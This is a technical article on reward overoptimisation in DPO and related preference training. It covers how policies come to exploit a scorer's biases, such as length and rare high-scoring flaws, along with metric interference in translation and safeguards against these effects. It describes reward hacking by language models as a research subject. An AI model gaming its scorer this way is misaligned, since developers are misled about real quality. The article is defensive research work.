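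An equally bad answer can be useful if the policy produces it. For example, the repetition loops in the document-scanning project score very low, but once a model is in a loop, it gives each repetition a high probability. Alignment potential could therefore rank a pair containing such a loop highly, and training on it would discourage a failure that occurs in practice. DCRM would probably still rank the pair low, because a long loop differs from a correct transcription by hundreds of tokens.

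## When the policy learns to satisfy the scorer

A policy trained on a scorer's labels can keep earning higher scores while its answers get worse. Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, report an example from reinforcement learning. They used PPO to train Alpaca-7B, a small chat model, against a reward model that ordered 83% of unseen test pairs correctly. The reward rose throughout the run, but GPT-4o, standing in for human judges, preferred the trained model to the original in 50.8% of comparisons after 79 steps and only 46.8% after 158.

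Researchers call this overoptimisation or reward hacking. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) finds it in reinforcement learning, in DPO, and in systems that sample many answers and return the highest-scoring one. Researchers disagree about whether it occurs in DPO, because DPO uses scores computed before training starts.

### Overoptimisation and its neighbours

Several other problems can make a trained policy disappointing. Measuring both the labelling scorer's average and true quality on new prompts separates some of them:

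| Problem | Scorer's average | True quality |
|---|---|---|
| Label noise | Rises slowly | Rises slowly |
| Overfitting to the training pairs | Stops rising or falls | Stops rising or falls |
| Overoptimisation | Keeps rising | Stops rising, then falls |

A policy overfits when it learns individual pairs instead of what they have in common. Its gains then don't carry over to new prompts, even when measured by the scorer that labelled the pairs. The audio model TangoFlux probably overfitted when its developers trained it repeatedly on one fixed set of pairs, since its CLAP score fell along with the other measures.

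Label noise mostly slows learning, but it averages out only for kinds of answer that appear in many pairs. In *Sail into the Headwind*, Rashidinejad and Tian (2024) study a case with three possible answers, where the dataset covers a good answer well and a poor one hardly at all. If the rewards of these two answers differ by 1, the Bradley–Terry model gives the poor answer a 27% chance of beating the good one. If the poor answer wins the only such comparison in the dataset, DPO makes that answer more likely. The paper proves that in some cases of this kind the trained policy has at least about a 10% chance of falling more than 0.15 short of the best available policy, on a reward scale from 0 to 1. This holds for any β and any number of pairs above one. A good answer can also lose its only comparison by chance, and training then makes an initially good policy worse.

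A fall in the probability of the chosen answers, which is common in DPO, is not by itself a sign of overoptimisation. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, explain why to expect it. Developers often fine-tune the starting model on the chosen answers before DPO, so the chosen answers resemble samples from the reference model. Their average log-ratio is then approximately

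−KL(π₀ ‖ π),

which is zero at the start and negative as soon as the policy changes. In the team's experiments, quality rose at first while the chosen answers lost probability, and declined only after they had lost a good deal.

In *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Shi, Land and colleagues (2024) found a similar pattern in models with 7 and 35 billion parameters. Neither a higher probability for the chosen answers nor a wider gap between chosen and rejected answers reliably led to better answers. A curve with one bend fitted the relation between the chosen answers' probability and the win rate with about a quarter less error than a straight line. A fall in that probability became harmful when the policy's next-word predictions deteriorated, for example when the ten likeliest tokens together lost probability to the thousands of others. Shi and colleagues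 measured quality with a reward model, so their results depend on how good that model is.

A policy can also become overoptimised without deliberately seeking reward. A reward-seeking model chooses its answers based on how it expects them to be graded, so it would write differently if it believed the grader had changed. An overoptimised policy may write long answers only because training made them more probable. In ordinary DPO, the policy has access to neither the scorer nor the scores.

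### The argument that DPO never queries the scorer

In reinforcement learning, the policy generates new answers and the reward model scores them. Some of these answers are unlike anything in the reward model's training data. If the reward model scores them too highly, training makes them more common, and the policy shifts further toward answers that the reward model scores unreliably.

Dai and colleagues measured this effect by pairing answers that a policy wrote during PPO with the starting model's answers to the same prompts. They compared a small reward model with a larger one, which had labelled the small model's training data and also defined which answer in each pair was better. The two models agreed on only 58.1% of pairs when the answers contained a token that was practically absent from the small model's training data in that context, and on 75.9% when they did not. Answers with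 such tokens became more common as PPO continued.

DPO does not use a reward model to score the policy's new answers, so Dai and colleagues conclude that the overoptimisation they study does not arise. They acknowledge that DPO can still overfit and can favour answers unlike those in its data. In their comparison, DPO's answers beat PPO's 62% of the time, but the PPO baseline had no KL penalty, which made it unusually weak.

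The narrow claim is correct, because a policy can't discover during plain DPO training which new answers the scorer overrates. To conclude that training on a scorer's labels is safe, one needs three further premises:

- The labels contain no systematic error that the policy could learn.
- Training on a fixed set of answers keeps the policy close to those answers.
- Nobody scores the trained policy's new answers and trains on them again.

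The evidence below contradicts the first two, and many developers deliberately break the third.

### Quality against distance from the reference model

Rafailov and colleagues (2024) ran the founding experiment on overoptimisation in DPO. They used 92,000 pairs of summaries of Reddit posts, labelled by people, and Pythia language models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. They trained each model for one pass over the data, with seven values of β and three losses. In terms of the implicit margin m, the losses were:

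| Method | Loss | Effect on the margin |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | −log σ(m) | Always pushes it up |
| IPO | (m − 1)² | Pulls it towards 1 from either side |
| SLiC | max(0, 1 − m) | Pushes it up to 1, then stops |

GPT-4 Turbo compared each model's summaries of 256 unseen posts with the summaries in the dataset. The team plotted the win rate against the KL divergence between the policy and the reference model.

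With all three losses, quality rose with distance at first and then fell. Most runs with a small β, which lets the policy move furthest, peaked within the first quarter of the data, then got worse as the distance kept growing. That quarter is about 180 updates, and the learning rate took 150 updates to reach its full value. No pair had yet appeared twice, so memorising individual pairs can't explain the decline.

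The smallest model did worst, moving much further from its reference model than the larger ones did at the same β, and its quality began to fall almost immediately. DPO and SLiC gave similar results, while IPO kept the policy closer to the reference model and caused little or no decline in the 6.9-billion-parameter model. Quality declined under SLiC even though its loss gives no incentive to widen the margin past 1, so unlimited growth of the margin can't be the whole explanation.

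The team fitted the results with a curve that Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton had proposed for reinforcement learning in 2023:

R(d) = d (a − b log d), where d = √KL(π ‖ π₀).

Here a and b are fitted constants, and the win rate takes the place of the true reward R. The factor d makes quality rise at first, but the term −b log d eventually outweighs the gain. The curve peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1) and returns to zero at d = e^(a/b), which is 2.7 times as far from the reference model, or 7.4 times the KL divergence.

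This curve had half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence, but a quadratic in d fitted about equally well. The data therefore support a rise and fall but don't show that this formula is right. With 256 prompts, each win rate has a standard error of about 3 points, so the pattern across many runs is stronger evidence than any single peak. The team found similar declines with Gemma 2 2B on Anthropic's dialogue data.

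The loss and the share of pairs that the policy ordered correctly are ordinary training statistics, but neither predicted the win rate among models of the same size. Similarly, *The Viscosity of Logic* (2026) reports that across 13 settings for Llama-2-7B, a higher preference margin went with worse results on logic questions, with a correlation of −0.91. β may explain both, so the correlation doesn't show that the higher margin caused the worse results.

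People labelled the pairs in the 2024 experiment, so there was no automatic scorer whose average score could keep rising while quality fell. The experiment shows that training on a fixed set of comparisons can lower quality, which refutes the premise that such training is safe. It doesn't show that the policy had learned a flaw in the labels.

### Answers that the dataset does not contain

The DPO loss doesn't determine the total probability a policy gives the two answers in a pair. Rafailov and colleagues (2024) illustrate this with a prompt that has three possible answers. The dataset compares only the first two, and each wins once. If the reference model gives those two equal probability, every policy that also does so minimises the loss. One such policy gives each of them 50%, and another gives each of them 1% and the third answer 98%.

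A deterministic scorer wouldn't produce contradictory labels for the same pair, but probability can shift to outputs outside the training data even without contradictions. The team also trained a small network to choose paths through a tree, first by imitating three paths and then on a single preference between two of them. All three losses moved substantial probability to paths in neither set. The DPO runs varied a good deal between repetitions, as one would expect if many policies fit the data equally well.

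DPO's protection against this drift is weaker than the derivation suggests. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*, expand the loss around its starting point. For small margins,

−log σ(m) ≈ 0.693 − m/2 + m²/8.

The term −m/2 pushes the probability of the chosen answer up and that of the rejected one down. The term m²/8 restrains the policy, and if both answers come from the current policy, its average gradient points in the same direction as the KL penalty's. But in offline DPO the answers come from an earlier policy, so the squared term restrains the policy only on those answers. It can even lower the probability of both answers while raising that of answers outside the data.

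In a test case with four possible answers, the squared term and the true KL penalty pulled in nearly the same direction when β was large. As β shrank, they diverged, and at the smallest values they could pull in opposite directions. So the restraint works while the policy is close to the reference model but weakens as the policy moves away, when restraint is most needed.

Nguyen and colleagues also summarise experiments by Tang and colleagues (2024), who compared offline methods, which train on fixed data, with methods that sample new answers throughout training. Both eventually lost quality as the policy moved away from the reference model, but the offline methods lost more, so never querying the scorer during training didn't make them safer. Differences in data coverage and quality did not convincingly explain the result.

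The policy may also be unable to represent the preferences in the data. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) shows that DPO can then reverse some preferences and lower the average reward, even when every label is correct. It also shows that the outcome depends heavily on which pairs are in the dataset.

None of these mechanisms specifically targets the scorer. Probability that shifts away from the dataset's answers may go to answers that the scorer would rate poorly, in which case the average score also falls and gives a warning. Overoptimisation in the strict sense also requires a systematic error in the labels.

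### Choosing by score already exploits the scorer's errors

DPO never queries the scorer during training, but the pipeline scores every candidate beforehand. Picking the highest-scoring candidate selects for the scorer's mistakes as well as for good answers.

*Quality-Aware Decoding for Neural Machine Translation* (2022) shows the effect of such a search without any training. The researchers had four translation systems produce up to 200 candidates per sentence and selected the one with the highest score on COMET-QE, an early COMET metric that needs no reference translation. They compared it with the system's ordinary output, which approximates the system's most probable translation. People rated the translations from 1 to 5.

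| System | COMET, ordinary output | COMET, selected | Human rating, ordinary output | Human rating, selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to German, large | 0.580 | 0.601 | 4.28 | 4.19 |
| English to Russian, large | 0.536 | 0.621 | 3.62 | 3.25 |
| English to German, small | 0.303 | 0.407 | 3.68 | 3.67 |
| English to French, small | 0.481 | 0.555 | 3.92 | 3.63 |

COMET improved in all four cases and the human ratings fell in all four, though one drop was trivial. Professional annotators also examined the output of the two large systems and confirmed the decline. In the Russian translations, they found 80 critical errors after selection, compared with 49 in the ordinary output. COMET did not reveal the decline because it is closely related to COMET-QE and probably makes many of the same mistakes.

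Optimising for metrics sometimes helped. The researchers also ranked candidates by a weighted combination of four metrics and the translation system's own probability, with the weights tuned to raise COMET. The chosen translations received higher human ratings than the ordinary output for all four systems, significantly so for the two small ones. Even so, COMET became less reliable for identifying the best method. The method with the highest COMET score for all four systems had the highest human rating for only two.

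A developer who builds preference pairs selects the chosen answer the same way. The study doesn't show that the resulting labels would be wrong, because it compared the selected translation with the system's ordinary output, not with a low-scoring candidate. The selected translation could be better than the rejected one and still worse than what the policy would normally write.

### What a minimum gap does to scorer bias

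The normal-error model from the earlier section treats every scoring error as random. To include scorer bias, let the score of an answer be

s = q + b + e,

where q is quality, e is random error, and b is the effect of some feature that the scorer rewards regardless of quality. Suppose that each has a variance of 1 and that all three are independent.

The score gap between two random answers now has a variance of 6, of which quality, bias and noise each contribute 2. A gap of d therefore contains on average d/3 of quality, d/3 of bias and d/3 of noise. The remaining uncertainty about the difference in quality has a variance of 4/3, so

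P(correct order | gap d) = Φ(d/√12).

At a gap of 2, the higher-scoring answer is better 72% of the time, compared with 84% in the model without bias.

Now let the biased feature be length, and let one unit of b correspond to 50 words. A minimum gap has these effects:

| Minimum gap | Pairs kept | Chosen answer is better | Chosen answer is longer | Average lead in quality | Average lead in length |
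|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 70% | 70% | 0.65 | 33 words |
| 2 | 41% | 82% | 82% | 1.13 | 56 words |
| 4 | 10% | 92% | 92% | 1.68 | 84 words |

The labels become more accurate, but the chosen answer also becomes more likely to be the longer one, at exactly the same rate. The ratio of bias to quality stays at one to one whatever the threshold, and would stay at four to one if the bias had four times the variance of quality. A developer who checked only how often people agreed with the labels would see accuracy rise from 70% to 92% and might conclude that the filter had solved the problem.

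Noise makes up the same share of the score gap as the scorer's bias toward length, but only the noise cancels out over many pairs. Given enough data, the policy in this model learns to favour quality and length equally, with or without a minimum gap. Filtering can reduce the number of pairs needed to learn the scorer's preferences, including its bias.

### Rare errors in the widest gaps

So far, scoring errors have followed a normal distribution, which makes large ones rare. Suppose instead that one answer in a hundred has a flaw that makes it worthless to readers but adds 10 to its score. Fluent text in the wrong language could have this effect on a translation metric. To isolate the effect, ordinary answers get the original score, q + e, without the length bias.

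| Minimum gap | Pairs kept | Pairs with a flawed chosen answer | Labels correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 2% | 74% |
| 2 | 33% | 6% | 87% |
| 4 | 6% | 31% | 68% |
| 6 | 2% | 88% | 12% |

A moderate threshold still helps, because it removes many noisy pairs and few pairs are flawed. A higher threshold removes nearly all the ordinary pairs but hardly any of the flawed ones, so the pairs that remain are mostly gross errors.

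Sampling more candidates causes the same problem without any filter. With five answers per prompt, 5% of prompts include a flawed answer. With 200 answers, 87% do, and the flawed answer nearly always has the highest score. Pairing the best-scoring answer with a low-scoring one would then teach the policy to produce the flaw on most prompts.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves a general version of this result. Each answer's score is the sum of its quality and an independent error, and the proof concerns answers whose score exceeds a threshold. If extreme errors are sufficiently more common than extreme quality, the average quality of these answers falls back to the average for all answers as the threshold rises. If larger errors become rare fast enough, as in a normal distribution, average quality rises without limit, provided that quality itself has no upper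 limit.

They also prove that when the reward is heavy-tailed, a policy can reach any average reward with an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the starting model. If the heavy tail comes from errors rather than quality, such a policy may be no better than the starting model. A small KL divergence therefore does not rule out this kind of failure.

The reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested looked better than this worst case. Starling 7B-alpha's rewards for 16,000 short texts written by a Llama chat model were roughly normally distributed, and a search for texts with extreme rewards found nothing dramatic. But this sample can miss rare flaws. A flaw that affects one answer in 10,000 would appear only once or twice in 16,000 texts. A developer who samples 200 answers to each of 60,000 prompts scores 12 million answers, and about 1,200 of them would have the flaw. Some of the reassuring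 results also require scoring errors to be independent of quality, and Kwa and colleagues doubt that real errors are.

### When a length preference starts to do harm

With independent bias and noise, the model can explain why quality improves slowly, but not why it falls. A policy optimised equally for quality and length still gets better, but more slowly than it could. Quality can fall only if increasing the rewarded feature lowers quality at some point.

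Extra length often helps readers only up to a point. A slightly longer answer may include a useful explanation, while a much longer one buries it. Suppose the scorer adds one point for every 50 extra words, and the value of the extra length to readers is 0.4L − 0.1L², where L is the number of extra words divided by 50.

| Extra words | Scorer's bonus | Value to readers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
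| 50 | 1 | 0.3 |
| 100 | 2 | 0.4 |
| 150 | 3 | 0.3 |
| 200 | 4 | 0 |
| 300 | 6 | −1.2 |

If the starting policy's answers vary by about 50 words up or down, the longer answer in a pair is also better for readers, other things being equal. People who checked the labels would agree with the scorer, and requiring a minimum score gap would not improve the labels. The damage appears only when the policy's typical answer is more than 100 words longer than before. At 200 extra words, readers have lost all the benefit of the added length, while the score has risen steadily.

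A policy can reach such lengths without having seen them in the data, because a small β lets it go well beyond the length of the average chosen answer. In 2024, Rafailov and colleagues measured how much of the variation in the log-ratios of new answers length alone could predict. Length predicted more of it in the smallest model and in models held close to the reference model. The researchers suggest that a policy with little capacity, or little room to move away from the reference model, relies on the simplest feature that separates chosen from rejected answers.

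Length was not the only feature involved. When the team trained the 2.8-billion-parameter model with a length penalty, quality still rose and then fell as the model moved further from the reference model, possibly even more sharply.

### How repeated rounds restore the feedback loop

When a developer trains in rounds, the scorer rates answers that its earlier labels helped produce. Reinforcement learning has the same feedback loop, but here it runs perhaps three times instead of several hundred.

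Fresh rounds can correct one of the failures described above. If probability has drifted to bad answers outside the original dataset, those answers appear among the new candidates, and a competent scorer rejects them. This may partly explain why TangoFlux improved with fresh pairs and declined with fixed ones.

But the same step lets the policy build on the scorer's errors. If longer answers won in the first round, the second round's candidates start out longer, and the longest win again. The candidates may also move away from the answers on which the scorer is accurate. This happened in the PPO runs of Dai and colleagues, where responses eventually approached the maximum length the model could generate.

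The balance between quality and bias can also worsen from round to round. Suppose the policy improves until its answers differ only half as much in quality, while their lengths and the random errors vary as before. The variance of quality falls from 1 to 0.25, so bias contributes four times as much variance to the score gap as quality does. Among random pairs, the chosen answer is then better 61% of the time but longer 73% of the time. This happens without any change in the scorer, because the policy has used up the easy improvements in quality, while length has no comparable limit.

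In Tsai and colleagues' runs of Direct Nash Optimization, the average answer of a Mistral model grew rapidly from 1,375 to 7,506 characters. A large β during DPO may not prevent reward hacking if reinforcement learning follows. In *Pessimism's Paradox*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) report more reward hacking with a larger β, but they tested only three values on one model family.

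## How to check that the gain is real, and what limits the drift

A higher average score from the scorer that labelled the pairs shows that optimisation worked. If the prompts are new, it also shows that the policy learned something general instead of memorising pairs. It isn't evidence of better quality, because a policy that had learned only the scorer's biases would also score higher.

Better tests use evaluators whose mistakes overlap less with those of the labelling scorer. From weakest to strongest:

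| Test on new prompts | What can still produce a false gain |
|---|---|
| The training scorer | Any bias of that scorer |
| A held-out scorer of the same family | Biases from similar training data and design |
| A held-out scorer of a different family | Biases common to most scorers, such as length |
| A different family, with answers of matched length | Format, tone and other features of style |
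| Blind human comparison | The raters' own biases, and chance in a small sample |

This order assumes that the scorers are about equally accurate. An independent scorer that is nearly random can't confirm anything.

### Metric interference in translation

In *Adding Chocolate to MINT*, Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025) studied two cases of metric interference, their term for when the metric that evaluates a system, or a closely related metric, also influenced the system's output.

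In the first experiment, a small language model, Gemma 2B, was trained on 80,000 translations from a pool of 10 million. The translations were chosen either at random or for their high scores on CometKiwi, xCOMET or MetricX. Each metric gave its highest score to the model trained on its own selection. Most metrics also scored models trained on filtered data above the one trained on random data, so some of the gain was probably real, but the scores couldn't show which filter was best.

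In the second case, a metric chose among finished translations. A 7-billion-parameter translation model wrote 20 candidates per sentence, and the researchers kept the one that COMET scored highest on average when the other candidates served as references. For English to Chinese, the results were:

| Measure | Ordinary output | Selected with COMET |
|---|---|---|
| COMET | 87.22 | 88.38 |
| CometKiwi | 81.23 | 81.95 |
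| xCOMET | 87.27 | 87.95 |
| MetricX (lower is better) | 1.40 | 1.30 |
| chrF | 43.23 | 39.75 |
| BLEU | 44.46 | 40.21 |

A developer who had held out CometKiwi, xCOMET and MetricX to check the gain would have seen all three improve, which would have seemed to confirm it. But the two metrics that count matching words or characters fell sharply. This doesn't prove the translations got worse, because such metrics may be biased against output selected this way, as Pombal and colleagues note.

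In their sentence-level analysis, COMET still rose by almost 2 points on average among sentences whose chrF score didn't change. Between ordinary systems, a COMET lead of that size would mean that people almost always prefer the higher-scoring one. A similar distortion appeared in the 2024 WMT competition, where a system that selected its output with COMET came first for all 11 language pairs on automatic metrics, but not in the human evaluation.

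Pombal and colleagues propose a correction that needs no human ratings:

1. Collect translations from systems that did not use COMET, and score them with COMET and several other metrics.
2. Train a regression model to predict the COMET score from the other scores.
3. For the affected system, replace each COMET score with the prediction.

On the WMT data, the corrected score reproduced human comparisons between the affected system and its strongest competitors only slightly better than uncorrected COMET did, at 0.685 compared with 0.678, where 1 is a perfect result. With weaker competitors included, both reached 0.828. The correction can't remove all of the distortion, because the scores it starts from come partly from metrics related to COMET.

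Switching to another metric was no better. Among the strongest systems, accuracy was 0.652 for MetricX, 0.648 for xCOMET and 0.456 for chrF. The least accurate by far, chrF, is also the metric least related to COMET, so a developer should check several held-out scorers, including at least one from another family, and have people judge the outputs when the scorers disagree.

The team didn't test preference training. They expect interference to be weaker when a metric influences training than when it picks the final output, and their data-filtering results fit that. With DPO on metric-labelled pairs, interference may be stronger than with data filtering but weaker than when the metric picks the final output.

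### Preference leakage between language models

Language-model judges have a similar problem. *Preference Leakage* (2025) found that judges favour "student" models trained on data that the judge generated. The bias was stronger for smaller students and on subjective questions, and it was hard to detect. According to Tsai and colleagues' summary of the results, the average leakage score, which measures this favouritism, was about 24% when the judge and the data generator were the same model, and about 3% to 9% when they only belonged to the same family.

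Tsai and colleagues' main experiment is exposed to this bias because GPT-4o wrote the teacher's answers, rated the candidates and judged the trained models. They also ran a version in which Llama 3.1 70B rated the candidates. The model trained in that version gained 8.4 points in length-controlled win rate against GPT-4o, compared with 13.6 in the main experiment, and 9.3 points against an older GPT-4, compared with 20.5. A substantial part of the gain therefore doesn't depend on GPT-4o's ratings. The rest may come from leakage or from GPT-4o rating answers more accurately. The team didn't record who wrote the teacher's answers in the second version, so some leakage may remain in its results. Judging both versions with a model from a third family would help separate these explanations.

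### Matching the length

A length-controlled win rate becomes less reliable when the two models' answers seldom have similar lengths. In one run by Tsai and colleagues, a Mistral model's length-controlled win rate rose from 6.8% to 18.4% while its answers became more than five times as long. With such a large change in length, the result depends heavily on the assumed relation between length and the judge's verdict.

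A more direct check is to compare the two models only on prompts where their answers differ in length by less than, say, 10%, though this leaves fewer prompts, and those may be unrepresentative. Another is to give both models the same word limit, though users may never set one.

Matching would have helped to interpret a result from Nguyen and colleagues, who trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on Anthropic's dialogues with plain DPO and with a version that penalises length. The length-penalised policy had a higher win rate than the plain one when a reward model judged them (83.9% against 81.8%), but a much lower one when GPT-4 did (58.0% against 71.1%). Either the penalty removed useful content or GPT-4 favoured longer responses.

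Adjusting for length doesn't protect against other tricks. Tsai and colleagues cite a demonstration in which a program returned the same specially crafted text for every prompt and achieved a length-controlled win rate of 86.5% on AlpacaEval.

### Asking people about the pairs and the results

In *Cross-Preference Learning for Sentence-Level and Context-Aware Machine Translation*, Li, Lyu and colleagues (2026) show how to use human raters at both ends of the pipeline. They trained models to translate a sentence with or without the preceding text. They used COMET scores to label preference pairs and kept those with a gap of 0.2 to 10 points on a 100-point scale. Their loss is similar to DPO, but it has no reference model and also directly raises the probability of the chosen translation.

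The first check was on the labels. Raters scored 200 English-to-Spanish training pairs without knowing which translation COMET preferred. They rated the chosen translation higher in 112 pairs and the rejected one higher in 66, with 22 ties. Counting a tie as half, they agreed with COMET 61.5% of the time. That is low, but a minimum score gap of 0.2 points excludes little more than ties.

After training, Qwen3-8B's average COMET score rose from 87.1 to 88.0 without context and from 87.2 to 88.1 with it. This was the weakest kind of evidence, because COMET had also labelled the preference pairs. BLEU, which belongs to a different family of metrics, rose by less than a point. GPT-5, which saw the candidates in random order, graded the trained model higher by an average of 1.99 points out of 100 without context and 1.58 with it. People who didn't know which system had produced each translation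 rated outputs for 200 test sentences, and the trained model did better in both conditions.

Together, these results make a real improvement likely, at least for Spanish, even though more than a third of the labels may have been wrong. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the checks reduce the concern about metric bias but don't remove it. In another of their comparisons, pairs labelled by BLEU produced a model with a COMET score about one point lower, which they take as evidence that BLEU is a worse labeller. But COMET favours models trained on its own choices, so the comparison was biased against BLEU.

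A sample of 200 is enough to detect only fairly large effects. If people truly prefer the new model 60% of the time, about 200 independent comparisons give an 80% chance of a statistically significant result. If the true preference is 55%, the same chance requires almost 800.

### Safeguards when building the pairs

A developer can require two scorers to agree on the order of a pair, as the Tango 2 team did with two versions of CLAP. This works best against flaws peculiar to one scorer, such as the varied failures of MetricX that reinforcement learning exploited in *Mending the Holes* (2026). To see what it does about bias, take the earlier model in which quality, a length bias and random error contribute equally to a score, and add a second scorer with its own independent random error:

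| Second scorer | Pairs kept | Chosen answer is better | Chosen answer is longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 70% | 70% |
| Has the same length bias | 73% | 77% | 77% |
| Has no length bias | 63% | 85% | 65% |

If both scorers are biased towards longer answers, requiring them to agree makes the labels more accurate but also makes the chosen answer more likely to be the longer one. If the second scorer is unbiased, accuracy rises further and the preference for length weakens but doesn't disappear. Requiring agreement takes a second round of scoring and discards about a third of the pairs.

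Length is easy to filter. In *Bootstrapping Post-training Signals for Open-ended Tasks*, Huang, Chou and colleagues (2026) had one model write questions, answers and grading rubrics, then grade its own answers. They paired the best answer with the worst, and dropped tied pairs and pairs whose lengths differed by more than 100 words. A stronger model's ranking agreed with 85% of the resulting medical pairs, apparently counting ties as agreement, although the two models' full rankings had a correlation of only 0.34. The 85% doesn't show that the length filter helped, because the best and worst answers are easier to order, and the ablations didn't test the filter separately.

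Such a limit reduces a length preference but does not remove it. If one unit of bias in the model above again corresponds to 50 words, a limit of 100 words drops 16% of random pairs and leaves the chosen answer 19 words longer on average, down from 33. A limit of 25 words reduces this difference to less than 2 words but keeps only 28% of the pairs. The limit also removes pairs in which the longer answer is better because it is complete, and it has no effect on biases towards tone or format.

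When two scores measure different goals, a developer can filter preference pairs by the direction of improvement in the two scores. *DreamBoothDPO* (Ayupov, Nakhodnov and colleagues, 2025) trained image generators to draw a particular object, such as somebody's dog, in new scenes. One score measured similarity to photographs of the object, and the other measured similarity to the prompt. Improving either score alone made the other much worse, and training on a weighted average gave results that depended heavily on the weights.

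Suppose that the chosen image in one pair gains 0.10 in prompt similarity but loses 0.03 in object similarity, while in another pair it gains 0.04 and 0.03. The average gap is 0.035 in both, so a minimum gap treats the pairs alike. The direction filter instead uses the angle

atan2(gain in object similarity, gain in prompt similarity),

which is 0° when only prompt similarity improves and 90° when only object similarity does. The two pairs have angles of −17° and 37°. The balanced setting accepts −10° to 80°, so it drops the first pair and keeps the second.

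Raising the minimum gap until only 3% of the pairs remained hardly changed the course of training, but changing the accepted angles shifted the balance between the two goals. Both scores came from CLIP, the image counterpart of CLAP, and were also used for evaluation, so the user study is better evidence. For the larger of the two generators, assessors preferred the trained model in 31.7% of comparisons and the original in 20.5%, and saw no difference in 47.8%. The study compared the trained model only with the original, so it doesn't measure how much of the gain came from the filter.

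The filter also needs many candidates. Reducing the images per prompt from ten to four made the gains much smaller. Generating the 10,000 images for the setup that needed less compute took an hour on a data-centre GPU. An angle doesn't measure the size of the difference, so a tiny random difference can pass the filter, and a minimum gap is still useful. A bias common to both CLIP scores also passes.

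### Safeguards during training

Developers can raise β to limit drift. In Nguyen and colleagues' experiments on summaries of Reddit posts, most methods lost quality late in training at β = 0.01. But a larger β also reduces the improvement when the labels are good, and it limits how far the policy moves without controlling the direction. As described earlier, policies held close to the reference model relied more on length, and a rare flaw with an extreme score can do harm even when the KL divergence is small.

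Early stopping deals with the decline more directly. At β = 0.01, most methods reached their best win rate after 30% to 40% of the data, so a developer who saved checkpoints could have kept a better model and spent less on training. Choosing the checkpoint requires a held-out measure, because the training scorer's average may still be rising. But choosing the highest win rate on that measure also inflates the result. If ten checkpoints are equally good and each win rate has an independent error of 1.8 points, the highest-scoring one will look about 2.7 points better than it is. The final evaluation therefore needs different prompts and preferably a different judge. Early stopping can't help if the bias harmed the model from the start, or if the held-out measure has the same bias.

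Importance weighting lets the influence of a pair fade as the policy moves away from its answers. Nguyen and colleagues multiply each pair's DPO loss by

w = e^(log-ratio of chosen + log-ratio of rejected),

with an upper limit on w. (Their printed formula sets a lower limit, which contradicts their description.) The weighting makes old pairs stand in for samples from the current policy, which restores the link between the DPO loss and the KL penalty.

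The pair in the numerical example at the start had log-ratios of +2 and −3, giving it a weight of 0.37. A second pair with log-ratios of −1 and −6 has the same implicit margin, so plain DPO trains on both pairs equally. But the second pair's weight is only 0.0009, because the policy has almost stopped producing either answer. As more pairs reach this state, training slows down by itself.

On the Reddit summaries at β = 0.01, the weighted version kept its win rate to the end of the second pass and stayed much closer to the reference model. On Anthropic's dialogues, its win rate was 74.0% as judged by GPT-4, compared with 71.1% for DPO. On AlpacaEval, its plain win rate was 6.3%, compared with 5.8% for DPO, a difference well within chance. The weights need no extra sampling and little computation, but their upper limit has to be tuned, since a few pairs with very large weights could otherwise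 dominate.

The summary experiment used the same reward model to label the pairs and judge the results. It therefore shows that importance weighting limits drift when the scorer is right by definition. The weighting doesn't change any label, so a policy trained on biased pairs would still learn the bias.

### Penalties between rounds

Training in rounds gives a developer the chance to inspect new answers and correct the scorer before using it again. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, automated this for reinforcement learning. Their method, Dynalize, has not been tested with DPO. It works as follows:

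1. Every five training steps, a language model reads 32 recent answers with their reward scores and looks for undesirable habits that the reward model seems to encourage.
2. It may add one habit to a list of penalties. The system removes penalties that no longer apply to any answer.
3. A second language model checks every new answer against the list, and each match lowers the reward by 0.5.

The team trained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model to write replies for a counsellor and, separately, short stories. On external benchmarks, the average score was:

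| Training | Counselling, best checkpoint | Counselling, end | Stories, best checkpoint | Stories, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model only | 3.69 | 3.39 | 58.9 | 56.0 |
| With penalties | 3.92 | 3.84 | 62.1 | 60.8 |

When training used the reward model alone, the reward kept rising while both benchmark scores fell from their peaks. Early stopping would have avoided that fall, so comparing the best checkpoints gives a fairer estimate of what the penalties add. By that comparison, they add 0.23 points for counselling and 3.2 for stories. The model that proposed the penalties also judged the counselling results, which could have inflated the gain. However, the gap at the end of training was similar with a judge from another developer, 4.05 against 3.59.

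Baldo and colleagues also tried to repair the reward model. They added about 15,000 pairs in which the rejected answer showed one of the discovered habits, then trained a new policy against the new reward model. The benchmark score again rose and then fell while the reward kept climbing, and most of the habits this policy learned were new. The two reward models had almost the same accuracy on test pairs, 78.5% and 78.6%, so ordinary test accuracy did not reveal the problem.

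To use the idea with DPO, a developer could subtract the penalties from the scores before pairing the next round's candidates. A reinforcement learning run of 200 steps allows about 40 updates of the list, but three rounds of DPO allow only two, so a habit could spread through a whole round before anyone penalised it. The method also requires a judge to read every candidate, and it misses habits that are rare, that appear only after the last inspection or that the inspecting model also favours.

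### Biases that all the scorers share

Automatic checks fail together when the scorers make the same mistake. *When Metrics Reward the Worst Translations* (2026) found that several translation metrics scored severely wrong translations of social media posts higher than error-free ones. Many of the severe errors came from translating slang and cultural references literally, which keeps the wording close to the source. In 29% of the samples, xCOMET gave a score above 0.7 to a translation that people rated as poor.

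Suppose a policy produces one literal and one idiomatic translation of a joke. Metrics with this bias would all score the literal one higher. If the gap were wide and the translations were equally long, the pair would pass the agreement, length and minimum-gap filters. A held-out metric with the same bias would then score the trained policy's more literal style as an improvement. β, early stopping on such a metric and importance weighting could slow this change but not reverse it. Somebody who understands both languages and the joke would have to check the pair.

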